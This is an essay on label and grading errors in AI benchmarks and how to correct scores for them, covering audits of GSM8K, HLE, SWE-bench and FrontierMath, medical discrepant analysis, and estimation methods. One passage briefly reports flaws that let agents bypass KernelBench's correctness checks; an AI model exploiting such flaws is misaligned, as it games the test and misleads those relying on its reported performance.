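A benchmark can mark correct answers wrong even when its answer key is perfect. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine benchmarks for faults of any kind, using only a record of which models got which questions right. They started from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about the model, its chance of getting a question right must follow the Rasch model, which is Land and Bikel's formula with *a* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 0, so that only the model's ability and the question's difficulty matter. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so success on any question should correlate positively with success on every other question and with the total score.

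Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, that average scaled against chance variation, and its correlation with the total score. They flagged the questions with the lowest values. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed faults in up to 42 of them (84%), depending on the benchmark. A sound question can also be flagged if it tests a different skill from the rest, so flagged questions still need to be checked.

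DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K before revision and the second-highest afterwards. Wrong answers in the key are unlikely to be the main reason. A Stanford AI Lab post describes a check of 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard. About 30 were faulty. Of these, 28 had grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00", one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer in the key. Grading faults like these can make a model rank much lower because it writes its answers in an unexpected format, even if its mathematics is correct.

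Grading faults also produced the largest rises in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined results on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers, most of the faults were in the grading. On UGPhysics, which also uses a language model as a judge, 18 of 22 cases were faults in the benchmark and three were faults in the grading.

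After the corrections, average scores on these benchmarks rose by 46 points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader would have to reject about half of its correct answers to lower its score by that much. But the researchers also removed flawed questions, so the scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions. On the physics part of HLE, where most of the faults were in the questions and answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, both with tools.

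### How many current tasks are faulty

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. A major fault makes the task unsolvable as set.

This 25.7% covers all of the audit's three groups of faults, so it is not a label error rate. An instruction fault means the task description is unclear or incomplete, for example when it asks for a sorted list but the test accepts only one unstated order. An environment fault means the computer set up for the task lacks something it needs, such as a program the instructions tell the model to use. Evaluation faults include wrong reference answers and graders that reject good work or accept bad work.

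Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2% of tasks) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Faults in the instructions made up 65% of the major faults in mathematics and 69% in science. Evaluation faults made up more than half of the major faults in safety and in retrieval, where graders often have to judge long answers.

In one of several checks, reviewers examined 56 reported major faults from 12 widely used benchmarks and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partly correct reports. Because the sample is small, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. If 73% held across all 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from the reported 25.7% to about 19%. It could be somewhat higher than 19% because some tasks had several reported faults.

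The developers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had fixed 21 faults without seeing the audit. A version of the audit that also used records of agents at work had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches, so the auditor misses real faults as well as reporting false ones. The audit's two versions also often disagreed. Across the benchmarks that had both, the version that used only the task materials gave a major rating to about 53% of the faults that the other version rated as major. The estimate that roughly a fifth to a quarter of tasks are faulty seems reasonable for the whole collection, but the list of faulty tasks is much less certain.

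FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve, had an error rate far above the 13% average. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Neither page gives a model's score on both versions, so the pages do not show how much the errors affected scores.

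### Which scores rose and which fell

The table compares each model's scores before and after correction. Each year is that of the test or of the paper that reports it.

| Benchmark | Share found faulty | Who checked | Model and year | Raw score | Corrected score | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | About 10% | Crowd workers (Beyer and colleagues) | ResNet-50, 2020 | 76.1% | 82.9% | Up 6.8 |
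| ImageNet | About 10% | Crowd workers (Beyer and colleagues) | NoisyStudent-L2, 2020 | 88.4% | 90.6% | Up 2.2 |
| ImageNet | About 12% | Trained annotators (Volkov and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, 2026 | 72.5% | 77.6% | Up 5.1 |
| ImageNet | About 12% | Trained annotators (Volkov and colleagues) | EVA-02, 2026 | 91.33% | 91.38% | Up 0.05 |
| HLE | 25% (question or answer changed) | Experts, with models (Zhai and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 | 40.4% | 48.2% | Up 7.8 |
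| HLE | 25% (question or answer changed) | Experts, with models (Zhai and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2026 | 24.9% | 36.4% | Up 11.5 |
| HLE, physics | – | Experts (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 47.3% | 78.7% | Up 31.4 |
| FOLIO | 42.5% | Two logic-trained reviewers (Brunello and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | 50.9% | 74.2% | Up 23.3 |
| MALLS | 42% | Two logic-trained reviewers (Brunello and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, 2026 | 49.0% | 68.0% | Up 19.0 |
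| MedCalc-Bench | At least 27% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with physicians on 50 items (Ye and colleagues) | Four frontier models, 2026 | 62.5–69.4% | 16–23 points higher | Up |
| Medical questions | 125 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 (*From Small to Large*) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | 86.8% | 89.9% | Up 3.0 |

Including models not shown in the table, these projects compared raw and corrected scores 71 times, and the corrected score was higher every time. The comparisons overlap, since 40 are on ImageNet. Some projects also looked for faults mainly in items that models had got wrong, which made them more likely to find corrections that raise scores. But the 2026 ImageNet team, the HLE team and the two logic reviewers examined every item in the sets they chose, whether or not models had got it right, so selective searching can't explain the whole pattern.

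Scores rose most where a model had to produce an exact formula or number, because there are many possible wrong answers and a model is unlikely to match an incorrect key by accident. They rose least for strong classifiers trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. This also explains why the strongest model gained most on FOLIO, while the strongest classifiers gained least on ImageNet. Wrong labels normally lower a better model's score more, as they do when errors are independent, but the ImageNet classifiers had improved partly by learning the labels' systematic errors.

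Correction does lower some scores, either because a model repeats wrong labels or because a grader is too lenient. Skywork's reward model, for example, would lose points if the labels that Land and Bikel flagged were corrected. In software engineering, Wang and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, where a model repairs real programs and a set of tests checks whether the repairs work. Weak tests inflated scores by an order of magnitude by passing bad repairs. They also cite flaws that let agents bypass the correctness checks in KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips.

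Whether corrections raise or lower SWE-bench scores can depend on which faults people look for. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their audit had flagged from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, average performance rose by 9.9%. Stricter tests would lower scores on the same kind of task. People have a reason to inspect a task when a repair fails, but they seldom re-check a repair that passed, so published corrections probably understate how often benchmarks accept wrong answers.

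## How the choice of items to re-check biases a corrected score

Reviewers usually look for wrong labels among the items a model was marked wrong on, because when a good model makes a surprising mistake, the label is often the real error. Correcting one of these labels raises the score if the model's answer was right and leaves it unchanged if the answer was wrong either way. Reviewers never see the items where the model's answer matches a wrong label, because those were marked correct. The corrected score can therefore only stay the same or rise, even when the raw score was already too high.

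### An example with 400 items

Suppose researchers draw 400 items at random from a large benchmark, and a model's answers match the labels on 344 of them, for a raw score of 86%. Twenty of the labels are wrong. The model's answer matches the wrong label on 12 of these items, is correct on 5 and is wrong in a different way on 3. Its true accuracy is (344 − 12 + 5)/400 = 337/400, or 84.25%.

Reviewers who make no mistakes now re-check only the 56 items scored wrong. They find eight wrong labels, and the model had answered five of those items correctly, so its score rises to 349/400, or 87.25%. The raw score was 1.75 points too high, and the corrected score is 3 points too high, even though every change to the key was right. If they had re-checked only the 344 items scored right, the corrected score would have been 332/400, or 83%, which is 1.25 points too low.

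The raw score differs from true accuracy by *e*(*s* − *r*). Re-checking only the apparent mistakes removes the part that depends on the recovery rate, *r*, and leaves the rest:

one-sided corrected score − true accuracy = *es*.

In the example, that is 5% × 0.6, or 3 points. A one-sided audit therefore brings the score closer to true accuracy only if *r* is more than twice *s*, so it can make the score less accurate even when the raw score is too low. With 5% of labels wrong, a recovery rate (*r*) of 50% and a repeat rate (*s*) of 40%, the raw score is half a point too low and the one-sided correction is two points too high. On ImageNet, re-checking only EVA-02's apparent mistakes would have raised its score by about three points, but the full relabelling in 2026 hardly changed it.

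A one-sided audit is still useful as an upper limit, because true accuracy can't be higher than its result if the reviewers are reliable.

Even re-checking all 400 items doesn't settle whether the raw score on the whole benchmark is too high. The estimated gap of 1.75 points comes from 12 items that count one way and 5 that count the other, and its standard error is

√((0.03 + 0.0125 − 0.0175²)/400) = 1.03 points.

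The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.3 to 3.8 points, which includes zero. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time. If the same proportions held throughout the benchmark, researchers would need to re-check about 1,100 random items to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about the same procedure in the 1990s. The standard test for chlamydia was to grow the bacterium in cell culture. New tests that amplified its DNA could detect infections that culture missed, but a comparison with culture counted those detections as false alarms. The proposed remedy was *discrepant analysis*, in which a laboratory tests every specimen with both methods and runs a confirmatory test only when the two disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated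 with use of discrepant analysis*).

Hadgu (1996) objected in *The Lancet*, in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, that discrepant analysis makes estimates of sensitivity and specificity too high, even if the confirmatory test is perfect, and that nobody should use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) replied in the same journal with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. A later response, *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from trusting culture alone. Discrepant analysis had only a small bias when estimating specificity, generally less than culture alone. Its accuracy in estimating sensitivity depended critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

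An invented example shows how both the criticism and the defence can be correct. Of 1,000 people, 100 are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and never gives a false positive. The new test detects 90% of the infected, whether or not culture detects them, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. The laboratory runs a perfect confirmatory test on the 36 people who are positive on the new test and negative on culture.

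| | True value | Measured against culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Specificity | 99% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

The confirmatory test corrects the estimate of specificity by showing that 27 of the 36 apparent false alarms were real infections. But it makes the estimate of sensitivity, which was already right, too high, because three infected people missed by both culture and the test being evaluated still count as healthy. If culture also gave false positives for 1% of healthy people, the estimate of sensitivity would drop to about 85%, because nobody would have re-tested the people who tested positive only on culture.

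The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before companies can sell them, sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients. A new test agrees with an older one on 211 of them (95.9%), and a perfect third test supports the new one in eight of the nine disagreements. Counting those eight as agreements raises the total to 219 (99.5%). But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right about only 212 (96.4%). The revision therefore replaced a figure that was half a point too low with one that is about three points too high.

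The FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" and notes that settling the disagreements with a coin flip would also improve agreement. On the 400-item benchmark, flipping a coin for each of the 56 apparent mistakes would mark about half of them correct and raise the score to about 93%. So a higher score after a one-sided audit is not evidence that the reviewers were right.

The agency recommends leaving the original results alone and reporting the third test's results separately, as some recent studies do. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, for example, re-tested 86 disagreements between a new system and its comparator. The third test matched the new system in 55 cases and the comparator in 31, but the paper did not reclassify any results, noting that the third test had its own limitations and was used only on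 disagreements.

Benchmark researchers have a better reason to change their labels, because other people will reuse the answer key. Correcting a clearly wrong label improves the key no matter how someone found the error. But it is a mistake to treat the score on a selectively corrected key as an estimate of true accuracy.

### Two audits that started from suspicious items

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revises a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. Zhang's team re-checked questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and changed 106 items. Zhang calls the re-checked questions a "biased slice" and says that the error rate across the whole benchmark is still unknown, because nobody has audited a random sample.

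The 106 changes make up 9.8% of the benchmark, but that isn't a label error rate. In 58 cases the recorded answer was wrong or incomplete, or wrongly treated the question as answerable or unanswerable. Another 38 questions were ambiguous or defective, and the last ten referred to a document that the benchmark had mistakenly replaced with a different file. If all 58 corrections are right, at least 5.4% of the labels were faulty, but the audit gives no upper limit. A capable system disagreed with the key on about 95 counting and listing questions that the team left unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong.

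Zhang's claim that errors of this kind are "maximally costly" to a strong system is true only of the errors the audit could find. A system loses no marks when it gives the same wrong answer as the key, and the reviewers had no reason to check those questions. The revised key may also favour the system whose answers led reviewers to the errors. That system gets credit wherever reviewers accepted its answer, while a rival that correctly answered other mislabelled questions is still marked wrong on them.

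*First-Order In-Context Shapley* audited HH-RLHF's test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers. It flagged 450 pairs whose labels seemed inconsistent with those of similar pairs, based on how a small language model's predictions changed when it saw a similar pair first. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each flagged pair alongside the similar pair that conflicted with it most. It found the label wrong for 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of a randomly chosen comparison group.

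The flagging worked, raising the share of errors by a factor of 1.7. But if the random group's rate of 18.4% is right, the test set contains about 1,570 wrong labels, of which the audit confirmed only 191. Those 191 are unlikely to be typical. Three models disagreed with the labels on 61% to 70% of the flagged items, compared with 35% to 39% of the whole test set. The search therefore favoured items where models and labels disagreed, although nobody had set out to re-check only the models' mistakes. Label errors that models repeat are probably more common among the unflagged items.

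The 18.4% also depends on the judge. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same flagged cases as Gemini, all three models gave the same verdict on 48% of them. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of these cases, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. (Gemini's figure is higher here than the 31.5% because it includes cases where the fault was in the similar item.) If the judges had given verdicts at random at these rates, all three would have agreed about a third of the time, so 48% is not much better than chance. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model is before it calls a label wrong. The finding that flagged items contain more errors than random ones is more reliable than the error rate for either group, because the same judge produced both rates.

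### Deleting disputed items

Some researchers delete items with wrong or disputed labels instead of correcting them. This changes which items the score covers. The table shows how different choices affect the score in the 400-item example.

| Items re-checked | What happens to wrong labels | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 344/400 | 86.0% |
| All 400 | Corrected | 337/400 | 84.25% |
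| All 400 | Deleted | 332/380 | 87.4% |
| The 56 scored wrong | Corrected | 349/400 | 87.25% |
| The 56 scored wrong | Deleted | 344/392 | 87.8% |

Even after a complete audit, deleting the 20 items gives a score of 87.4%, which is three points too high. That is the model's true accuracy on the remaining 380 items, but the model was right on only 5 of the 20 deleted ones.

Deleting mislabeled items biases a corrected score little when those items are about as hard for the model as the rest. On HH-RLHF, one trained model scored 68.45% against the original labels. Its score rose to 69.19% when the researchers deleted all 191 confirmed errors, and to 69.18% when they reversed 142 of the labels and deleted the other 49. The two results are almost identical because the model agreed with 69% of the reversed labels, close to its score on the other items.

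Disputed items are often harder, though. The dermatology model discussed earlier did much worse on cases that divided the experts, so deleting those cases would raise its score without any change in the model. The FDA warns of the same problem in studies that leave out patients who are difficult to diagnose. For unclear test results, one option it suggests is to report performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Benchmark researchers could do something similar. If reviewers can't settle 10 of 400 items, and the model is right on 330 of the other 390, its accuracy on all 400 is between 82.5% and 85%. Deleting the ten would give 84.6%, near the top of that range.

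Deleting an item is easier to defend when it has no usable answer, as with the ten questions about the missing document in *MMLongBench-Doc*. Even then, "not answerable" is arguably the true answer, since it is the correct answer to other questions in the benchmark.

### Reviewers who share the model's mistakes

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the model. When a label is right and the model is wrong, such a reviewer changes the label to match the model. When both are wrong in the same way, the reviewer leaves the label alone. If reviewers accept every correct answer and a share *h* of the model's wrong ones, then

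corrected score − true accuracy = *h*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the model's true accuracy. In the 400-item example, the model is wrong on 63 items. Reviewers who accepted a quarter of those answers would arrive at a score of about 88%. If they accepted only one in nine, they would arrive at 86%, the same as the raw score, and would conclude that label errors made no difference.

This is a particular risk when one language model reviews another's answers. The researchers who audited HH-RLHF acknowledge that agreement between their judges and the tested models may partly reflect shared biases. On flagged items where Gemini found no contradiction, the tested models still disagreed with the human label 53% to 61% of the time, so Gemini wasn't simply agreeing with the models.

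People may also accept a model's mistake if they see its answer first. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) tested systems that link names in a text to Wikipedia pages. They showed crowd workers links from two systems and from the benchmark, and asked them to accept, change or remove each one. The systems had mediocre scores against the benchmark's labels but nearly perfect precision according to the workers. The workers often accepted the systems' links at a higher rate than the benchmark's.

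Ding and colleagues conclude that exact matching against the labels is too strict. That is probably part of the explanation, because a reasonable link may not match the recorded one exactly. But they also describe the *default effect*, people's tendency to accept whatever option they are shown, which would raise acceptance rates for the systems and the benchmark alike. The experiment had no group of workers who chose links without seeing a proposal, so it can't separate the two explanations.

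### Designing a sound audit

The simplest sound design is to re-check a random sample of items, whether or not the model's answer matched the label. If that takes too much work, researchers can re-check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. The FDA accepts this approach as long as the calculation accounts for the different sampling rates.

In the 400-item example, they might re-check all 56 disagreements and 100 of the 344 agreements. If they found three shared mistakes among the 100, they would estimate that the 344 contain about 10, and that the true accuracy is (349 − 10)/400, or about 85%. This takes 156 reviews instead of 400, but the estimate is rough. Three in 100 is compatible with anything from 4 to about 27 shared mistakes among the 344, which puts the model's accuracy on the 400 items between about 80.5% and 86%. The sample of agreements needs to be large because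 shared mistakes are rare and each one found represents several unchecked ones.

Reviewers should decide on an answer before they see the model's answer, and preferably before they see the label. If reviewers need a list of candidate answers, researchers can mix the label and the models' answers in random order without identifying their sources. For medical tests, the FDA similarly recommends that experts construct a new standard independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects specimens.

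Researchers should also write down how to handle ambiguous items before they know which models would benefit. Zhang found that *MMLongBench-Doc* had no consistent rule for questions about things that are absent from a document. Of the questions beginning "how many", 14 had the answer 0 and 56 had the answer "not answerable", although some questions in the two groups had essentially the same form. Zhang's rule accepts "none" if the page or picture the question refers to exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it, but not if, for example, the page doesn't exist.

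Zhang's team applied this rule to all 208 questions labelled "not answerable", not just those the system had got wrong, and accepted an additional answer for 14 of them. This avoids selecting items by the system's mistakes, but accepting an additional answer can still only raise scores. The rule is also easy to misapply. For one question, "none" seemed to be a correct answer through two rounds of review, until an automated check found one matching item in the document. If the team had accepted "none", the benchmark would have counted a wrong answer as correct, and no later step would have caught the mistake.

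At least two reviewers should judge each item separately, and researchers should report how often the reviewers agree. Asking the same reviewer twice is a much weaker check. In the HH-RLHF study, Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 cases from the training data when it was run again, far more often than the three different models agreed on the test set.

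## Two ways to correct the same score, and why they disagree

Re-checking enough items to measure true accuracy is often too expensive. Researchers can instead calculate a corrected score from the raw score and an estimate of the label error rate, but two reasonable-looking calculations adjust the raw score in opposite directions. Suppose a model scores 86% on a test with two equally common classes, and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. The two calculations give 90% and 82.4% as the model's true accuracy.

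### Inversion and averaging

The calculation that gives 90%, *inversion*, works backwards from the earlier two-class formula for independent errors, raw score = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). Solving it for the true accuracy, *a*, gives

*a* = (raw score − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*) = (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 90%.

*Averaging* treats the answer key as uncertain and takes the mean of the scores the model would get under every possible set of true answers. Each label has a 95% chance of being right. An answer that matches the label therefore counts as 0.95 of a correct answer. An answer that doesn't match counts as 0.05, the chance that the label is wrong and the model right. The result is

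raw score × (1 − *e*) + (1 − raw score) × *e* = 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 82.4%.

Inversion assumes that, given the true answer, the model's answer provides no further information about the label, so the model is as likely to be right on a wrongly labelled item as on a correctly labelled one. Averaging assumes that, given the label, the model's answer provides no further information about the true answer, so a label that differs from the model's answer is as likely to be right as one that matches it. The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 items.

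| | Inversion's assumption holds | Averaging's assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, model matches it | 855 | 817 |
| Right label, model gives the wrong answer | 95 | 133 |
| Wrong label, model repeats it | 5 | 43 |
| Wrong label, model gives the true answer | 45 | 7 |
| Raw score | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 82.4% |

The raw score and the label error rate are the same in both columns, so no calculation from those two numbers can show which column is right. The columns differ in the repeat rate, *s*, which is 10% under inversion and 86% under averaging. With two classes, the gap formula becomes

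true accuracy = raw score + *e*(1 − 2*s*),

and each correction amounts to a guess about *s*.

### Averaging applies the noise twice

If the errors are independent, label errors lower the score of a 90% accurate model to 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 86%. Averaging applies the same formula again, to the 86%, and gives 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.86, or 82.4%. That is the score the model would get if someone corrupted another 5% of the labels at random. The model's true accuracy is 40 points above chance, its raw score is 36 points above, and its averaged score is 32.4 points above. A perfect model would have a raw score of 95% and an averaged score of 90.5%.

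The mistake is easy to make because a label picked at random does have a 95% chance of being correct, but the chance is lower for a label that an accurate model disputes. In the left-hand column, the model disputes 140 labels, of which 45 (32%) are wrong, and matches 860, of which five (0.6%) are wrong. Averaging with these probabilities would give a score of 90%.

### Which models fit which assumption

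Averaging is exactly right for a model that has memorised the answer key. The model scores 100%, and averaging lowers that to 95%, its true accuracy on the test. Inversion gives (1 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 106%, which is impossible. It gives an accuracy above 100% whenever the raw score exceeds the ceiling of 1 − *e*.

Unless a model has memorised the labels, averaging requires it to match wrong labels as often as right ones, and few of the models tested on re-checked benchmarks come close. EVA-02 matched 91% of ImageNet's labels overall but at most 66% of the wrong ones, since it gave a valid answer on the other 34%. Inversion doesn't fit EVA-02 either, because it implies that the model was right on about nine in ten of the mislabelled photographs. Skywork's reward model, which agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged, comes much closer to fitting averaging.

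Inversion fits best when the label errors are accidental, such as misclicks, and the model learned from other data. Even then it can overcorrect, because the items that labellers get wrong are often hard for models too. If the model in the example is right on 60% of the mislabelled items, its true accuracy is 87%, one point above its raw score instead of the four that inversion adds.

Averaging is more plausible when labels are uncertain because the items lack information. If a photograph doesn't show whether a growth is cancerous, the dermatologists have to guess, and the model's prediction from the same picture adds little to their guesses.

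On a two-class test, inversion raises every score above 50% and averaging lowers it, regardless of how the model answered the mislabelled items. The direction of the correction depends only on the method's assumption, so neither corrected score is evidence of whether the raw score was too high or too low.

### Published methods that average

*How to Gauge the Quality of a Testing Method* (Gray, Ferson and Kreinovich, 2021) considers how to test a diagnostic method when the experts who supply the answers are unsure of them. An expert can state the probability that a diagnosis is right, or researchers can take it from the expert's record, so a doctor who was right 80% of the time gets 0.8. For experts who can't give a number, the paper suggests bets in which the expert chooses between a reward with a stated probability and the same reward if the diagnosis is right. Each choice halves the range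 in which the expert's probability can lie, so six choices fix it to within one percentage point.

If every diagnosis has the same chance *e* of being wrong, the expected precision is (1 − 2*e*) × raw precision + *e*, which is the averaging formula. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator, the number of actual positives in the sample, is also uncertain. Gray and colleagues simulate the number of positives among the flagged and unflagged cases many times and average the resulting ratios.

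The spam filter in the earlier example, whose errors were close to independent of the label errors, shows how far off this can be. Its raw precision was 83.8% and its true precision was 90.5%, but with *e* at 4% the formula gives 81.1%. Its raw recall was 88% and its true recall was 95%, but averaging gives about 76%. Under averaging, 4% of the 766 messages that both the filter and the labeller treated as legitimate, or about 31, would be spam. At most six were, because the filter repeated only six wrong labels. Using a separate reliability for each label (90% for "spam" and 97.5% for "legitimate") makes the precision estimate worse, at 75.8%.

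*Statistical Performance Metrics for Use with Imprecise Ground-Truth* (Lamiroy and Pierrot, 2016) makes the same assumption as averaging to estimate how likely a ranking of two programs is to be right. Its simulation changes each label with probability *e*, scores both programs again, and counts how often the leader stays ahead. In an example with ten items, the leader matches six labels and the other program matches four. Over 100,000 repetitions, the leader stayed ahead 75% of the time when *e* was 10%, and 59% when *e* was 20%.

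The simulation changes labels without regard to the programs' answers. With 5% label error, it shrinks a measured six-point lead to 5.4 points on average. If the errors were independent, though, the true lead would be 6.7 points. In that case, the simulation makes the ranking look less secure than it is.

Stutz and colleagues' uncertainty-adjusted accuracy for skin conditions also averages, because it takes the plausibility of each diagnosis from the dermatologists' rankings alone. Smyth and colleagues averaged too when they scored detections of volcanoes on Venus, counting a mark on a doubtful candidate as 0.6 of a detection. Both teams found that performance was lower than the usual scores suggested, but averaging by itself lowers the score of any model that matches the labels well. The assumption behind averaging is easier to defend for the skin conditions, where the reviewing dermatologists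 attributed most of the disagreement to inadequate information.

### Using the model's answers as evidence about the key

Lam and Stork's earlier estimate of a classifier's true error rate is an inversion. Su also assumes independent errors but reaches a corrected score by another route, improving the probabilities that averaging uses. The procedure needs the labels, the model's answers, the share of items in each class, and the rate at which each labeller errs. For two classes, it has five steps:

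1. Assume that the model flags half of the positives and half of the negatives, so that its answers carry no information.
2. For each item, use Bayes' rule to combine the class shares, the labels and the model's answer into a probability that the item is positive.
3. From these probabilities, calculate the model's expected recall and false-alarm rate.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new rates, and stop once they change by less than 0.001.
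5. Calculate the most likely values of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with a range for each.

The first pass ignores the model's answers, so it is the same as averaging and gives 82.4% on the 86% example. The second pass assumes the model is right 82.4% of the time, uses its answers as evidence about the key, and gives 87.8%. The next two passes give 89.2% and 89.7%, and the estimates settle at 90%, the same as inversion.

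The procedure never identifies which labels are wrong, because any mistake in doing so would carry over into the score. It can also combine several labellers who each labelled only some of the items.

Su tested it on 1,000 simulated items, a fifth of them positive. Five labellers of varying reliability supplied about 2.8 labels per item. The table compares the results with the classifier's scores against each labeller separately.

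| Metric | True value | Su's estimate | Scores against single labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 70.0% | 61.8–66.8% |
| Precision | 42.1% | 39.7% | 40.5–46.5% |
| Recall | 81.0% | 79.5% | 57.4–66.7% |
| F1 | 55.4% | 53.4% | 48.5–54.8% |

The 95% range for accuracy, 68.7% to 71.3%, included the true value. Choosing the most likely label for each item and then scoring against those labels gave a recall of 86.8%, nearly six points too high. Leaving out the model's answers, which is equivalent to stopping after the first pass, gave estimates that were far off and ranges that missed the true values.

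The main procedure also worked in 100 further simulations with classifiers of very different quality. Its estimates were off by about one point on average. The standard deviation of its errors was also about one point, compared with ten to more than twenty points for the alternatives.

These results are strong, but the simulations met the procedure's assumptions. They drew the classifier's mistakes independently of the labellers' and gave the procedure the labellers' exact error rates. Su grants that independence may be a strong assumption but considers it typical, since a classifier answers without seeing the test labels. The classifier could still have learned mistakes from the training labels, though. In the 1,000-item table above, the procedure would return 90% for both columns, since the model's answers and the labels agree equally often in each. That estimate would be 7.6 points too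 high for the model that fits averaging.

### Bounds that need neither assumption

A raw score is never off by more than *e*, whatever the repeat rate. The model in the example must therefore have a true accuracy between 81% and 91%, or between 86% and 91% if it is right on at least half of the wrongly labelled items.

Lamiroy and Pierrot use the same reasoning to show that a ranking is certainly right if the gap between two programs is more than 2*e*. With 5% label error, the lead must be more than ten percentage points. A smaller lead may still be safe, because only the items on which the programs disagree can change their order. On 1,000 items, a program that leads by 60 items stays ahead unless at least 30 of the wrong labels are on items where it matches the label and its rival doesn't. That is possible with 50 wrong labels, but would take bad luck.

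*Partial identification* extends this approach to cases with more information by finding the highest and lowest values of a metric that are consistent with everything the researchers know. Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, apply it to classifiers trained on cheap labels from rules of thumb, crowds or other models. They point out that the assumption behind averaging would determine the classifier's accuracy, but they think it is unlikely to hold in many situations.

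They start from estimates of how the classifier's answers relate to the cheap labels and how the cheap labels relate to the truth. An optimisation program then finds the highest and lowest accuracy, precision, recall or F1 consistent with both.

For a single label with 5% errors, this gives the same range of 81% to 91%. The range can be narrower when researchers know where the errors are concentrated. In an extreme case, all 50 wrong labels might be among 100 items on which the labellers disagreed. If the model matches the label on all 100, it has repeated every wrong label, so its true accuracy is exactly 81%.

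These bounds assume nothing about how the classifier's mistakes relate to errors in the labels. But Maia Polo and colleagues still need to know how reliable the labels are, and without true answers they must estimate this from a statistical model of the labellers, which has its own assumptions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) similarly points out that Dawid and Skene's method can't recover the error rates of a panel of language models from their agreement unless the models' errors are independent. The paper instead uses outside checks to put a lower limit on a model's reliability, then uses that limit to bound the quantity of interest.

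### Shifting the raw score with a small audit

A random audit can replace the guess about *s* with a measurement. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of reliable answers with a large set of cheap ones. For a benchmark, the simplest version is

corrected score = raw score on the whole benchmark + (true accuracy − raw score) on the audited items.

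In the earlier audit of 400 random items, the model's raw score was 86% and its true accuracy was 84.25%, a difference of −1.75 points. If its raw score on the full benchmark of 10,000 items is 87%, adding this difference gives a corrected score of 85.25%. The difference is the gap *e*(*s* − *r*) with its sign reversed. The audit measures it directly, so nobody has to assume that the errors are independent or know *e* beforehand.

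The audit alone would give an estimate of 84.25%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Using the raw scores as well cuts the standard error to about 1.1 points, because the audit is then needed only to estimate the difference between raw and true scores, which differ on 17 of the 400 audited items.

The general formula multiplies the raw scores by a weight, λ, for both audited and unaudited items. A weight of 1 gives the version above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the raw scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the raw scores are biased, and that a suitable weight makes the estimate at least as precise as the audit alone.

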